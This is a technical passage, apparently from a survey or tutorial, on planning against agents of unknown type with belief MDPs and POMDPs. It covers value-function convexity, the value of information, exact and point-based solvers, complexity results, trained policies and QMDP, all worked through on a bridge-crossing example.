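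Hoang and Low also use the vectors to bound how much the value changes when the belief changes. The change is at most the largest entry in any vector times the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs. On the bridge, moving $p$ by 0.1 changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, so the value changes by at most $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$. The loss from acting on a slightly wrong belief is often much smaller. If the evidence supports 0.8 and the planner uses 0.9, it crosses and earns 4.8 on average, which is 0.32 less than the 5.12 it would earn by waiting.

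The theorem requires finite sets of actions and observations. If the planner observes a continuous quantity, such as the distance to another car, it has infinitely many conditional plans, and the value function can be curved even with two steps left. Even with finite sets, the number of vectors can grow very fast with the number of steps, so exact algorithms have to discard the ones that are never best.

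### What convexity means for information

If the value function is convex, free information never lowers the planner's expected return. This follows from *Jensen's inequality*, which states that the average value of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. When types are fixed, the average of the possible next beliefs is the present belief, so

$$\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, b)\, V(s, b^{a'}) \ \geq\ V(s, b).$$

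The difference between the two sides is the *value of information*. For a planner on the bridge with even odds and one decision left, observing the other agent without a penalty would raise the expected return from 2 to 4.2, so the observation is worth 2.2. Waiting to observe lowers the return by 1, so waiting earns 3.2 and beats the detour.

A reading from the sensor that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.92, which is less than the penalty for waiting. Waiting with that sensor therefore earned 1.92, and the detour was better.

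But the sensor is still useful at other beliefs. The plan "wait, then cross after a reading of 'yield' or take the detour after a reading of 'refusal'" has the vector $(5.44, -1.6)$ and therefore the value $7.04p - 1.6$. This is the best plan when $p$ is between about 0.51 and 0.71. At $p = 0.625$ it has a value of 2.8, while crossing and the detour each have a value of 2. If the sensor is right two-thirds of the time or less, the plan still does better than the detour against a courteous agent and better than crossing against a pushy one, but at every belief at least one of the two alternatives is as good or better. Kaelbling and colleagues describe plans of this kind, which no single alternative dominates but two alternatives together do.

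Information has no value if it can't change the decision. At $p = 0.1$, seeing the other agent yield raises the belief to 0.5, and seeing it refuse lowers the belief to about 0.01. With one step left, the planner takes the detour in both cases, so it gains nothing by watching. Both beliefs lie on the same linear piece of the value function, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. A clear view of the other agent is worth most at $p = 0.625$, where the planner is indifferent between crossing and the detour, rather than at $p = 0.5$, where it is most uncertain about the type.

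The tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, illustrates a similar point. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* describes a version in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. With one step left, opening a door is better than listening only if the planner is more than 90% sure which door is safe. One growl raises the belief from even odds to only 0.85. With two steps left, the information from listening therefore has no value to a planner at even odds, even though its uncertainty is greatest there. With three steps left, a second matching growl can raise the belief to 0.97, and opening a door then has an expected reward of about 6.7.

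Kaelbling and colleagues explain convexity by saying that uncertain planners choose less suitable actions and so tend to earn less, which makes the value function bowl-shaped. In the tiger problem, the one-step value is 10 at both ends and −1 in the middle. They add that the bowl can be tipped on its side. This happens in the bridge example, where the value is 2 when the agent is certainly pushy and 3.2 at even odds. Convexity guarantees that the average value after learning more is at least the value at the current belief.

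Convexity also limits how much the planner can gain by learning. A convex function lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints. On the bridge this line is $8p + 2(1 - p)$, the expected return if the planner learned the agent's type before it started. At even odds the line is at 5, so observing the agent could raise the planner's return by at most 3 over the detour.

The guarantee about free information applies only to the average under the planner's own beliefs. A courteous agent refuses one time in ten. When it does, a planner that waited will take the detour, although crossing would have earned 8 on average. If the candidates don't include the true policy, more information can also lower the average, as in the earlier example of an agent that yields 55% of the time.

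In games, being informed can also hurt an agent if the other agents know it is informed and change their behaviour. This can't happen in the belief MDP, because types respond only to what they have seen and done. They can't respond to what the planner knows unless the planner's actions reveal it.

### When the number of steps is unlimited

The value function remains convex when there is no limit on the number of steps. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) proves this for maximising the probability of reaching a target. The value function is built from weighted sums with non-negative weights, maxima and limits, all of which preserve convexity. The same reasoning works for discounted rewards.

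But the function need not be piecewise linear, because the planner now has infinitely many conditional plans, and the upper edge of infinitely many lines can be a curve. For example, the lines $2cx - c^2$, one for every number $c$, have the curve $x^2$ as their upper edge. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose cost functions are piecewise linear. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, summarises Sondik's results as showing that the optimal value function is sometimes piecewise linear, and that when it isn't, a piecewise linear and convex function can approximate it as closely as desired. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, also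 proved that near-optimal value functions with finitely many pieces exist.

The bridge is one of the cases where the function stays piecewise linear. Suppose the encounter continues until the planner crosses or takes the detour, and each wait still costs 1. The value function gains two lines, with rounded coefficients:

$$V(p) = \max(2,\ 0.68 + 4.57p,\ 6.4p,\ 7.91p - 1.19,\ 16p - 8).$$

Both new lines come from one looping plan with two memory states, A and B:

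- In A, the planner waits. After a refusal it takes the detour, and after a yield it moves to B.
- In B, the planner waits. After a yield it crosses, and after a refusal it goes back to A.

Starting in A is best when $p$ is between about 0.29 and 0.37, and starting in B is best between about 0.78 and 0.84. The plan can loop because a yield and a refusal together return the belief to where it was. The planner therefore needs only finitely many lines, even though the encounter could go on forever. At $p = 0.5$ the value is still 3.2, since one observation takes the belief to 0.9 or 0.1 and the planner then acts immediately. At $p = 0.3$ the extra time raises the value only from 2 to 2.05.

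The looping plan is a finite-state controller, like the ones used earlier to represent other agents. Its payoffs come from a small system of linear equations, as *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains. Against a courteous agent, for instance, the returns from starting in A and B satisfy

$$A = -1 + 0.9B + 0.1 \times 2, \qquad B = -1 + 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1A,$$

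which gives $A \approx 5.25$ and $B \approx 6.73$. Hansen points out that an optimal finite-state controller always exists when the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex, but that some problems have no optimal finite-state controller.

When rewards are discounted, the planner can closely approximate the infinite-horizon value by solving a finite problem with many steps. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards never exceed 10 in absolute value, the rewards after step $n$ change the value by at most $100 \times 0.9^n$. With 66 steps, the finite-horizon value is within 0.1 of the infinite-horizon value at every belief. The planner can also bound the error during the calculation. According to *Value-Function Approximations*, if the latest step changed the value by at most $\varepsilon$ at every belief, the remaining error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1 - \gamma)$.

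In an appendix proof, Zhu and Lin state that the infinite-horizon value function is piecewise linear and convex, but the theorem they cite, from Smallwood and Sondik, covers only finite horizons. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that repeated Bellman updates converge to a unique solution. They use the property only to replace a least upper bound with a maximum, and the proof works without this replacement.

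### When there are infinitely many types

If the types form a continuum, a plan's alpha vector becomes a function. Suppose the agent on the bridge yields with an unknown fixed probability $y$, and $b(y)$ is the planner's probability density over it. The three useful plans with two steps left have these expected returns:

- detour: $\alpha(y) = 2$;
- cross: $\alpha(y) = 20y - 10$;
- wait, then cross after a yield or take the detour after a refusal: $\alpha(y) = 20y^2 - 12y + 1$.

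The value of a plan is now the integral $\int b(y)\, \alpha(y)\, dy$, which is linear in $b$ even if $\alpha(y)$ is nonlinear in $y$. There are still finitely many plans, so the value function is a maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, and free information can't hurt on average.

With a uniform prior over $y$, the detour is worth 2, waiting 1.67 and crossing 0, so the planner takes the detour. This planner expects a yield half the time, like the planner with even odds between courteous and pushy. But after seeing one yield, it raises its predicted chance of another only to 2/3, whereas the planner with two types would raise it to 0.82. Watching is worth less to this planner because a single action reveals less about the agent's future behaviour.

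In the bridge example, a plan with $n$ steps multiplies at most $n$ action probabilities together, so its function is a polynomial of degree at most $n$, and the planner need only store its coefficients. With more complicated policies, the functions may not have a compact form. The planner can then approximate the continuum with a finite list of types, so that each function becomes an ordinary vector again.

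### When the update is not Bayesian

The proof requires the denominator of Bayes' rule to be the probability of the observation, so that the two cancel. If the temperature $\beta$ in Zhu and Lin's update is not 1, the denominator doesn't cancel with $P(a' \mid s, b)$, and the numerator isn't linear in $b$.

In the bridge example with $\beta = 0.5$, we can solve the Bellman equation with two steps left. If the other agent yields, the belief rises from even odds to 0.988, where crossing seems to be worth 7.80. The equation gives waiting a value of 3.90, but the plan still earns only 3.2, because changing the update doesn't change how the other agent behaves.

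The calculated value function is also no longer convex. It is about 2.70 at $p = 0.3$, 3.90 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.94 at $p = 0.7$. The average of the two outer values is 3.82, less than the middle value. A planner that used these values would give up some reward to avoid a penalty-free hint that moved its belief from 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7.

A plan's value also stops being linear in the belief if the planner doesn't update that belief. A planner that assumes its belief stays at $p$ after the first step, as in the fixed-belief MDP, values the plan "wait, then cross after a yield or take the detour after a refusal" at $12.8p^2 - 6.4p$. At even odds this is 0, but the plan actually earns 3.2. A solver that stores the value function as alpha vectors therefore needs a belief that follows Bayes' rule exactly. Zhu and Lin accordingly treat their Bellman equation as equivalent to a POMDP only when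 $\beta = 1$.

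## Solving the whole problem in advance

The planner can compute its alpha vectors before it meets any other agent. If the designer stores each vector with the first action of its plan, the vectors make up a policy for every state and belief. During play, the planner updates its belief, evaluates the current state's vectors at that belief, and takes the action stored with the best one. With 30 types and 1,000 vectors per state, a decision takes about 30,000 multiplications, or well under a millisecond.

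In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) call this a universal plan because it covers any belief the planner may reach, so there is no need to replan. The vectors already include the value of probing. The difficulty is computing them.

### Exact value iteration

*Exact value iteration* turns the induction proof from the previous section into an algorithm. Suppose each state has $N$ vectors, the planner has $|A|$ actions, and each action can lead to $|O|$ observations, where an observation is a pair $(a', s^+)$. At each step the algorithm then builds at most

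$$|A|\, N^{|O|}$$

new vectors per state. On the bridge the number is $2 + N^2$, because only waiting continues the encounter. If the encounter can last longer than two steps, the number of plans grows quickly, but few of them are ever best:

| Steps left | Conditional plans | Plans that are best at some belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 123 | 5 |
| 4 | 15,131 | 7 |

An algorithm that discards useless vectors after every step considers only $2 + 5^2 = 27$ candidates at the fourth step. Finding a vector that is dominated by a combination of others, but by no single one, takes a linear program with one variable per type and one constraint per remaining vector.

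The number of plans grows much faster in larger problems. If the planner and one other agent have five moves each, and each of the other agent's moves produces a different observation, there are 5 plans for one step, 15,625 for two and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for three. According to Pineau and colleagues, the time needed to find an exact solution can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. They add that with good pruning, the number of vectors often appears to grow only exponentially.

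Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, measured this growth on a problem with the same structure as an unknown type. Four experts each proposed a model of how a threatened population of Gouldian finches in Australia would respond to conservation measures. The managers could see the state of the population but did not know which model was right. With two visible states and four models, a standard exact algorithm needed 3,753 vectors and 349 seconds to plan five steps, while a version that kept the visible state separate from the belief, as $V(s,b)$ does, needed 2,052 vectors and 107 seconds. On a problem with 81 visible states and two models, the separation cut the time for four steps from 704 seconds to 0.59. The separation helps most when most of the state is visible, but the number of vectors still grows with every step.

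### Backups at chosen beliefs

*Point-based* methods compute vectors only for selected beliefs. At state $s$ and belief $b$, a backup first picks the best old vector for each observation:

$$\alpha_{a', s^+} = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \Gamma(s^+)} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \alpha(\theta).$$

It then uses the formula from the induction proof to combine these choices into one new vector for each action, and keeps the vector that has the highest value at $b$.

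Suppose the other agent is equally likely to be courteous or pushy at the first step on the bridge. The vectors for the second step are $(8, -8)$ for crossing, $(2, 2)$ for the detour and $(-1, -1)$ for waiting. After a yield, the weights $b(\theta)\,\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$ are 0.45 for courteous and 0.05 for pushy, so crossing scores 3.2 and the detour 1. After a refusal the weights swap, so crossing scores −3.2 and the detour 1. Waiting is best in neither case. For waiting first, the backup therefore combines crossing after a yield with the detour after a refusal. This gives the familiar vector $(6.4, 0)$, which the backup keeps because it beats both the detour and crossing at even odds. The backup compares three vectors for each of the two observations and doesn't need to list the nine plans that begin with waiting.

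The new vector gives the return of an actual plan, so at any other belief it may be below the true value but never above it. At $p = 0.1$ it gives 0.64, while the detour would earn 2. Two more backups, at 0.1 and 0.9, add the missing vectors and make the value function exact. In general, each round of backups takes polynomial time and leaves at most one vector per chosen belief.

Pineau and colleagues' *point-based value iteration* (PBVI) alternates rounds of backups with additions to the set of beliefs. Most of its versions find new beliefs by simulating a step from the old ones, so that they spend no time on beliefs the planner can never reach. Let $\delta_B$ be the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest chosen one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The error after any number of steps is then at most

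$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, \delta_B}{(1 - \gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards. This bound is hard to use. With two types, rewards between −10 and 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing a belief at every hundredth gives a bound of 20. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would take 20,000 evenly spaced intervals, and with more types the number of beliefs needed for the same spacing grows exponentially.

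*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) presents an algorithm, HSVI, that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function and stops when the two are within $\varepsilon$ of each other at the starting belief. The resulting policy's expected return from that belief is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. With discounting, the algorithm always stops.

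On the bridge at even odds, always taking the detour gives a lower bound of 2, and assuming the type is learned for free gives an upper bound of 5. HSVI explores the action with the highest upper bound, because choosing by the lower bound could leave a better action unexplored forever. Here it explores waiting, which could be worth as much as $-1 + 0.5 \times 7.4 + 0.5 \times 2.6 = 4$, while crossing is worth 0 and the detour 2. If an action with a high upper bound turns out to be poor, exploring it lowers its bound until another action has a higher one.

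HSVI next follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. The value lies between 2 and 7.4 after a yield and between 2 and 2.6 after a refusal, so HSVI follows the yield and finds an exact value of 6.4. By convexity, this also lowers the upper bound after a refusal to 2.49. The bounds at the first step are then 3.2 and 3.44. A second pass, through the refusal, brings both bounds to 3.2. Smith and Simmons reported that HSVI ran more than 100 times faster than other solvers on some standard problems, and they also applied it to a rover-exploration problem with 12,545 states.

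*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on the beliefs that the planner would reach if it acted optimally, which can be very few. On a bridge with no limit on the number of steps, a planner that starts at even odds and keeps waiting could reach infinitely many beliefs, but the best plan reaches only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The paper shows that finding a near-optimal value remains NP-hard even when this smaller set is simple, because the set isn't known in advance. Given a set of points covering it, the rest would take polynomial time. SARSOP therefore uses its bounds to estimate the set, and drops beliefs that only a suboptimal action would reach. On the finch problem with 81 visible states, a version that represented the visible state separately took 19 seconds, compared with 423 for ordinary SARSOP.

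### Enumerating the beliefs

When the planner can reach only finitely many beliefs, as in the eight-card poker game, it can list them all and solve the belief MDP like any other finite MDP, without alpha vectors.

Suppose the bridge encounter lasts up to 20 steps. A planner that keeps waiting could see 1,048,575 different histories, counting all lengths. But its belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of yields and refusals, so there are 210 pairs of step and belief. The planner starts at the last step and works backwards through the pairs.

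If the types are deterministic, the planner can also enumerate the possible beliefs. Each observation either rules out a type or is consistent with it, so the belief is always the prior rescaled over the remaining types. Ten types give at most 1,023 beliefs per state, one for each nonempty set of types. Because the set of remaining types can only shrink, van der Vegt and colleagues can use the solutions for small sets to solve larger ones. This doesn't work if every type sometimes acts at random, because the planner then never rules one out.

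### How hard the problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a POMDP with a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It therefore almost certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, a planner most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, because the universal plan may be too large to store or consult.

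Planning remains hard even if a good policy is enough. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) cites earlier work showing that approximating the optimal value to within a constant is PSPACE-hard. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) show that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms with a guaranteed distance from the optimum are unlikely or impossible.

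Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the problem is *undecidable* with an unlimited number of steps, even with discounting. No algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy's value reaches a given threshold. HSVI is still guaranteed to stop, because it only has to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. If the best value equals the threshold exactly, narrowing the bounds never shows whether a policy reaches it.

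These results all concern the hardest cases. Kurniawati and colleagues cite a theorem that an approximate solution can be computed efficiently when a small number of points lies close to every reachable belief, and many practical problems may meet this condition.

### When the hidden type never changes

Chadès and colleagues proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps even when the type is fixed. Their proof starts from a known hard problem in which a player must identify which of several possibilities is true. The player can ask a limited number of questions, gets partly random answers, and earns a reward only for a correct identification. The true possibility never changes, but choosing the right questions is still hard. Each question corresponds to a probing action.

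Planning time depends heavily on the number of types. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) considers slot machines whose payout probabilities depend on which of $M$ hidden contexts, corresponding to types, is fixed for an episode of $H$ steps. Point-based value iteration finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time that grows as $(H^2/\varepsilon)^{O(M)}$. Only the number of contexts appears in the exponent, so a long interaction is manageable with two or three types but not with 30.

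Deterministic types and a deterministic environment also help, because a fixed plan then produces only one history against each type. A plan for 30 types and 100 steps therefore needs at most 3,000 entries. Its value is easy to check, but the plan may be hard to find. Bovy and colleagues prove that planning in deterministic POMDPs remains NP-complete when the planner maximizes its result in the worst of several environments instead of its average under a prior.

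A fixed type does matter when the number of steps is unlimited. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study goals such as reaching a target, where the value is the probability of success. Many questions about such goals are undecidable for general POMDPs, but Bordais and Raskin can approximate the value to any precision when the hidden environment is drawn from a prior and stays fixed.

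The algorithm gradually eliminates environments. Whenever the planner takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ between environments, its belief changes. After enough of these actions, at least one environment very likely has a probability close to zero. The algorithm then removes that environment, which changes the value by no more than the environment's remaining probability, and continues with the smaller problem. When one environment is left, it solves an ordinary MDP. The algorithm needs polynomial memory if the input probabilities are in unary, and exponential memory otherwise.

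Even with two environments, this approximation has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. But Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) show in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that, for a fixed number of environments, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide the narrower question of whether the planner can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 in all of them. Bordais and Raskin prove that the answer is the same under any prior that gives every environment a positive probability.

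### Training a policy before play

With several other agents, the alpha vectors become too long. On Zhu and Lin's 12 × 12 map with four agents, each vector would need 614,125 entries, one for each joint type, even if the planner stored a separate belief about each agent. A neural network could instead take the state and the 255 numbers in those separate beliefs as input.

The designer trains such a network by reinforcement learning. At the start of each training episode, a program draws the other agents' types from the prior and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. Training adjusts the network to raise its average return across episodes. Bayes-optimal policies maximise this average, so a perfectly trained network would probe the other agents whenever doing so raises its expected return.

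The network can also be a recurrent network or another sequence model that takes the planner's raw history as input. The designer then needs only programs for it to practise against, and doesn't need to know the probabilities of their actions. But the network has to learn its own summary of the past. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, note that recurrent policies can perform well, but that their internal states are hard to analyse or to interpret as beliefs.

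A policy that reads the history also has the training prior built into it. Suppose it learned on a bridge where half the agents are courteous and half are pushy, and then moves to a bridge where only one in ten is courteous. It still waits first, because nothing in its history shows the change, and earns 0.64 on average. If a policy takes the belief as input and its training included such starting beliefs, it can start with a 0.1 probability that the other agent is courteous instead of 0.5, choose the detour and earn 2.

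MeLIBA, from the 2021 paper on deep interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning, combines the two approaches. It trains a network to turn the history into an approximate belief about the other agents, and trains the policy alongside it. The planner doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, and the prior enters only through the agents it trains with.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to Lux AI Season 3, a competition in which two teams steer fleets of spaceships across a partly hidden map. An episode has five matches against the same opponent, and the game's hidden features stay fixed throughout. The agent's network has a short-term memory that resets after each match and a long-term memory that lasts for the whole episode. A classifier estimates which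 of four styles the opponent is playing (aggressive, defensive, territorial or economic), and the agent mixes four sub-policies in proportion to these estimates. Shih and colleagues report higher win rates for this agent than for recurrent and non-recurrent baselines.

Two features of this design depart from Bayes-optimal planning. First, weighting sub-policies by the belief can leave out probing. If each sub-policy on the bridge were the best response to its own type, the mixture at even odds would cross half the time, take the detour half the time, and earn 1 on average without waiting. Training the sub-policies together can correct this but isn't guaranteed to. Second, the agent earns a bonus in training for reducing its uncertainty, which rewards information even when it can't change a decision. Shih and colleagues limit this distortion by reducing the bonus from match to match.

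### What training does not guarantee

Reinforcement learning gives no bound like HSVI's, so the network's average return shows how well it performs but not how much better it could do. Zhu and Lin found that training usually plateaued before it converged, and they conjecture that the cause is a gap between strategies that work and strategies that are optimal.

The bridge example suggests how this could happen. Early in training, the network acts almost at random at the second step, so waiting at the first step is worth about −0.7, while the detour is worth 2. Training therefore pushes the network towards the detour. Waiting could become the better choice only after the network learns to cross following a yield, but the less often it waits, the less practice it gets at that second step. A network stuck on the detour earns exactly 2 in every episode, which can be mistaken for steady success.

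A designer can look for this by comparing the return with what the planner would get if it knew the type, which on the bridge is 5 at even odds. A return of 2 leaves a gap of 3, which is a reason to look further but not proof that the network is failing, since the best possible return without knowing the type is 3.2. A more direct check is to force the network to wait and compare its choices after a yield and after a refusal, which will be the same if it isn't using the observation.

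Rare types cause a less visible failure. If one agent in a thousand is pushy and the network earns 10 less than it could against that agent, the average return falls by only 0.01, so training does little to correct the mistake. Reporting the return against each type separately would reveal the mistake. A point-based solver doesn't have this problem at its chosen beliefs, because a backup works equally well however rarely the planner reaches a belief.

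The network may also meet an agent unlike any in its training. Suppose an agent always yields at the first step and never at the second. A network that learned the best plan for even odds would wait, see a yield, cross and lose 11 in total. The exact solution would make the same mistake, since its types did not include this policy either. But a planner with an explicit belief makes predictions that the designer can test against the record, as described earlier. A network that maps histories directly to actions makes none, so the designer may notice only that its returns are lower than in training. Testing the network against policies held out of training can expose the weakness earlier, but only for the kinds of policy the designer thought to hold out.

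## Replanning during play

A plan made in advance has to cover every belief the planner might reach, although a single encounter takes it through only a few of them. The planner can instead compute as it goes, in a loop:

1. Plan from the present state $s$ and belief $b$.
2. Take the first action of that plan.
3. Observe what the other agents do and which state follows.
4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and return to step 1.

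If the planner solved the belief MDP exactly in step 1, the loop would choose the same actions as the universal plan. Solving it exactly usually takes too long, so planners that work during play approximate the solution. They differ mainly in how they treat future learning. Replanning gives them the current state and belief at every step, but it can't correct a wrong assumption that the planner repeats each time.

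### Planning without expecting to learn

The simplest choice for step 1 is the fixed-belief MDP, which averages the other agents' behaviour under the current belief $b$ and assumes that the belief never changes. The planner can solve this MDP once and follow the resulting policy to the end, or update $b$ after every step and solve a new MDP.

Zhu and Lin point out that the second option is inconsistent. At each step the planner assumes that its belief will never change, but updates it one step later. In the bridge example with even odds, this planner takes the detour for 2 when waiting would earn 3.2. Replanning can't recover the difference, because the detour ends the encounter.

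Replanning does help when the planner gets information without having to seek it. Suppose the planner must spend one step driving up to the bridge, whether it then crosses or takes the detour, and can watch the other agent on the way. At the start it expects to take the detour and earn 2. If the other agent yields, the planner replans with a belief of 0.9 and crosses, for an expected reward of 6.4. Otherwise it takes the detour. It earns 4.2 on average, more than twice what it predicted. This kind of planner uses information it gets anyway, but never gives up reward to get more.

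In one of Zhu and Lin's case studies, set on a crowded map, a fixed-belief planner got stuck when it never updated its beliefs. With updates, it could infer that an agent that had stood still for long enough was unlikely to hit it. In another, on a 3 × 3 map with one other agent, there was too little time to learn by watching. An exact POMDP policy reached the goal in 5 steps, while the fixed-belief planner took 7, with or without updates. Computing the exact policy took about two hours, even on this small map.

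The fixed-belief MDP can also overestimate the reward a plan will earn. Suppose a reward depends on the other agent yielding once and then refusing, and the two candidate types are "always yields" and "always refuses". Neither type does both, so the planner can't get the reward. But if the belief gives the types equal probability, the averaged agent yields and then refuses a quarter of the time, so the planner may pursue the reward anyway.

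### QMDP: expecting to learn everything at once

*QMDP*, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, makes the opposite mistake. The planner first solves the game against each type separately. Let $Q_\theta(s, a)$ be the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then playing optimally against a type known to be $\theta$. During play the planner chooses

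$$\arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a).$$

At the first step on the bridge, the values are:

| Action | Against courteous | Against pushy | QMDP value at $p = 0.5$ | True value at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 |

The planner loses 1 by waiting. It would then cross if the agent is courteous, for a total of 7, or take the detour if the agent is pushy, for a total of 1. QMDP averages these to 4, which is correct only if the planner knows the agent's type for certain by the second step. One observation leaves it 90% sure, and waiting is worth 3.2. The QMDP value of an action is never below its true value, because a planner that learned the type after one step could always ignore that information. That is why HSVI's first upper bound for waiting was also 4.

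In this case the optimism does no harm. The planner waits, updates its belief and makes the right choice at the second step, where only one decision remains and QMDP is exact. But QMDP waits whenever $p$ is between 1/6 and 0.9, while waiting is best only between 0.3125 and 5/6. At $p = 0.2$ it waits and earns 1.28, when the detour would earn 2.

The larger problem is that the QMDP value of an action doesn't depend on what the action reveals. If the other agent's moves are invisible, QMDP still values waiting at 4, so the planner waits, learns nothing, takes the detour and ends with 1. In a 20-step encounter it would wait 19 times, because QMDP always assumes that the type will be known at the next step, and end with −17. If the planner can wait while watching, for a reward of −1, or wait while looking away, for a reward of −0.9, it looks away, because QMDP values that at 4.1. The true value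 of looking away is 1.1, compared with 3.2 for watching.

On Zhu and Lin's 3 × 3 map, QMDP took 6 steps, between the exact policy and the fixed-belief planner. It takes very little time during play because it only has to update $b$ and compute a weighted average. Before play, however, it must solve one MDP for every joint type, and the 12 × 12 map with four agents has 614,125 joint types.

### Layered search

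Zhu and Lin combine these methods in one search that looks ahead from the present $(s, b)$ in three layers. For the first $n$ steps, the planner imagines updating its belief after every action it might see, as in the Bellman equation of the belief MDP. For the next $m$ steps it keeps the belief it has reached, as in the fixed-belief MDP. At depth $n + m$ it stops and uses a heuristic estimate, $\mathrm{Eval}(s, b)$. The other planners are special cases:

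| $n$ | $m$ | Heuristic | Resulting planner | Value of waiting at $p = 0.5$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | not used | Fixed-belief MDP | 1 | Detour |
| 0 | 0 | QMDP values | QMDP | 4 | Wait |
| 1 | ∞ | not used | One belief update, then fixed-belief MDPs | 3.2 | Wait |
| ∞ | 0 | not used | Exact belief MDP | 3.2 | Wait |

One belief update is enough on the two-step bridge. After it, the planner has a belief of 0.9 or 0.1 and one decision left, so later observations can't affect any decision and the fixed-belief MDP is exact.

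A longer encounter can require a larger $n$. With no limit on the number of steps and $p = 0.3$, a planner with $n = 1$ values waiting at 1.92, so it takes the detour, which is worth 2. With $n = 2$, it calculates that a yield would raise its belief to 0.79, where watching once more is better than crossing. It therefore values waiting at 2.05, which is the true value to two decimal places.

When $\gamma < 1$, both kinds of backup are *contractions*, which means that they bring any two value functions closer together. Suppose two value functions $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\delta$ anywhere. For any one action, the rewards are the same under $u$ and $v$, so only the future terms differ. These are averages of $u$ and of $v$ with the same weights, multiplied by $\gamma$, so the action's two values differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. The maxima over all actions therefore also differ by at most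 $\gamma\delta$. Repeated backups must then converge to a single solution whatever heuristic they start from, so the heuristic doesn't matter when $n$ or $m$ is infinite.

The first layer converges to the value function of the belief MDP, but the second converges to that of the fixed-belief MDP. Increasing $m$ reduces the influence of a bad heuristic but can't remove the error of assuming a fixed belief. Increasing $n$ removes that error, but slowly. If the values below the first layer are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the error at the top is at most $\gamma^n \varepsilon$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 22 levels to shrink that bound tenfold. On the bridge $\gamma$ is 1, so the bound doesn't shrink, but two levels reach the end of the encounter.

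Zhu and Lin predict that deeper search will perform better. The contraction argument supports this for the largest possible error, but it doesn't guarantee that each extra level of search improves the choice in a particular situation.

Depth is expensive. If the planner lists every combination of its own action, the joint type and the others' joint action, the number of branches is

$$\big(|A| \times |\Theta| \times |A'|\big)^{n+m},$$

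where $|\Theta|$ is the number of joint types. With four agents on the 12 × 12 map, this is about 384 million for a single level. When beliefs about the agents are independent, the planner can first average each agent's policy separately, and 625 joint actions per level remain. Two levels then have about 390,000 branches and four have about 150 billion.

Zhu and Lin note that, because a level takes about the same computation in either layer, a planner whose belief updates need little computation may as well put all of its computation into $n$. An infinite second layer can still be worthwhile, because the planner can solve it as an ordinary MDP, visiting each state once per sweep however many branches lead to it.

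A shallow search depends on its heuristic, especially when the only reward comes from reaching a distant goal. Zhu and Lin build a heuristic from equilibria. The planner samples a destination for every other agent from its belief, and a fast solver finds collision-free paths for all the agents. If the planner's own path has length $l$, the estimated value is $\gamma^l$ times the reward for arriving. The planner averages this estimate over several samples. With 50 agents on a 32 × 32 map, the solver takes about ten milliseconds per call. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone will follow the collision-free plan, but the search that uses it can still reveal that an agent may do something else.

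### Monte Carlo tree search over beliefs

When even a shallow search has too many branches, the planner can sample them. Silver and Veness's POMCP planner does this with only a simulator of the environment. It builds a tree whose nodes are possible future histories, such as "waited, saw a yield". At each node it records how often it has tried each action and the average return that followed.

Every simulation starts by drawing a hidden state from the present belief. For an unknown agent this means drawing a type $\theta$ and keeping it for the whole simulation. At a node with history $h$, the planner chooses the action that maximises

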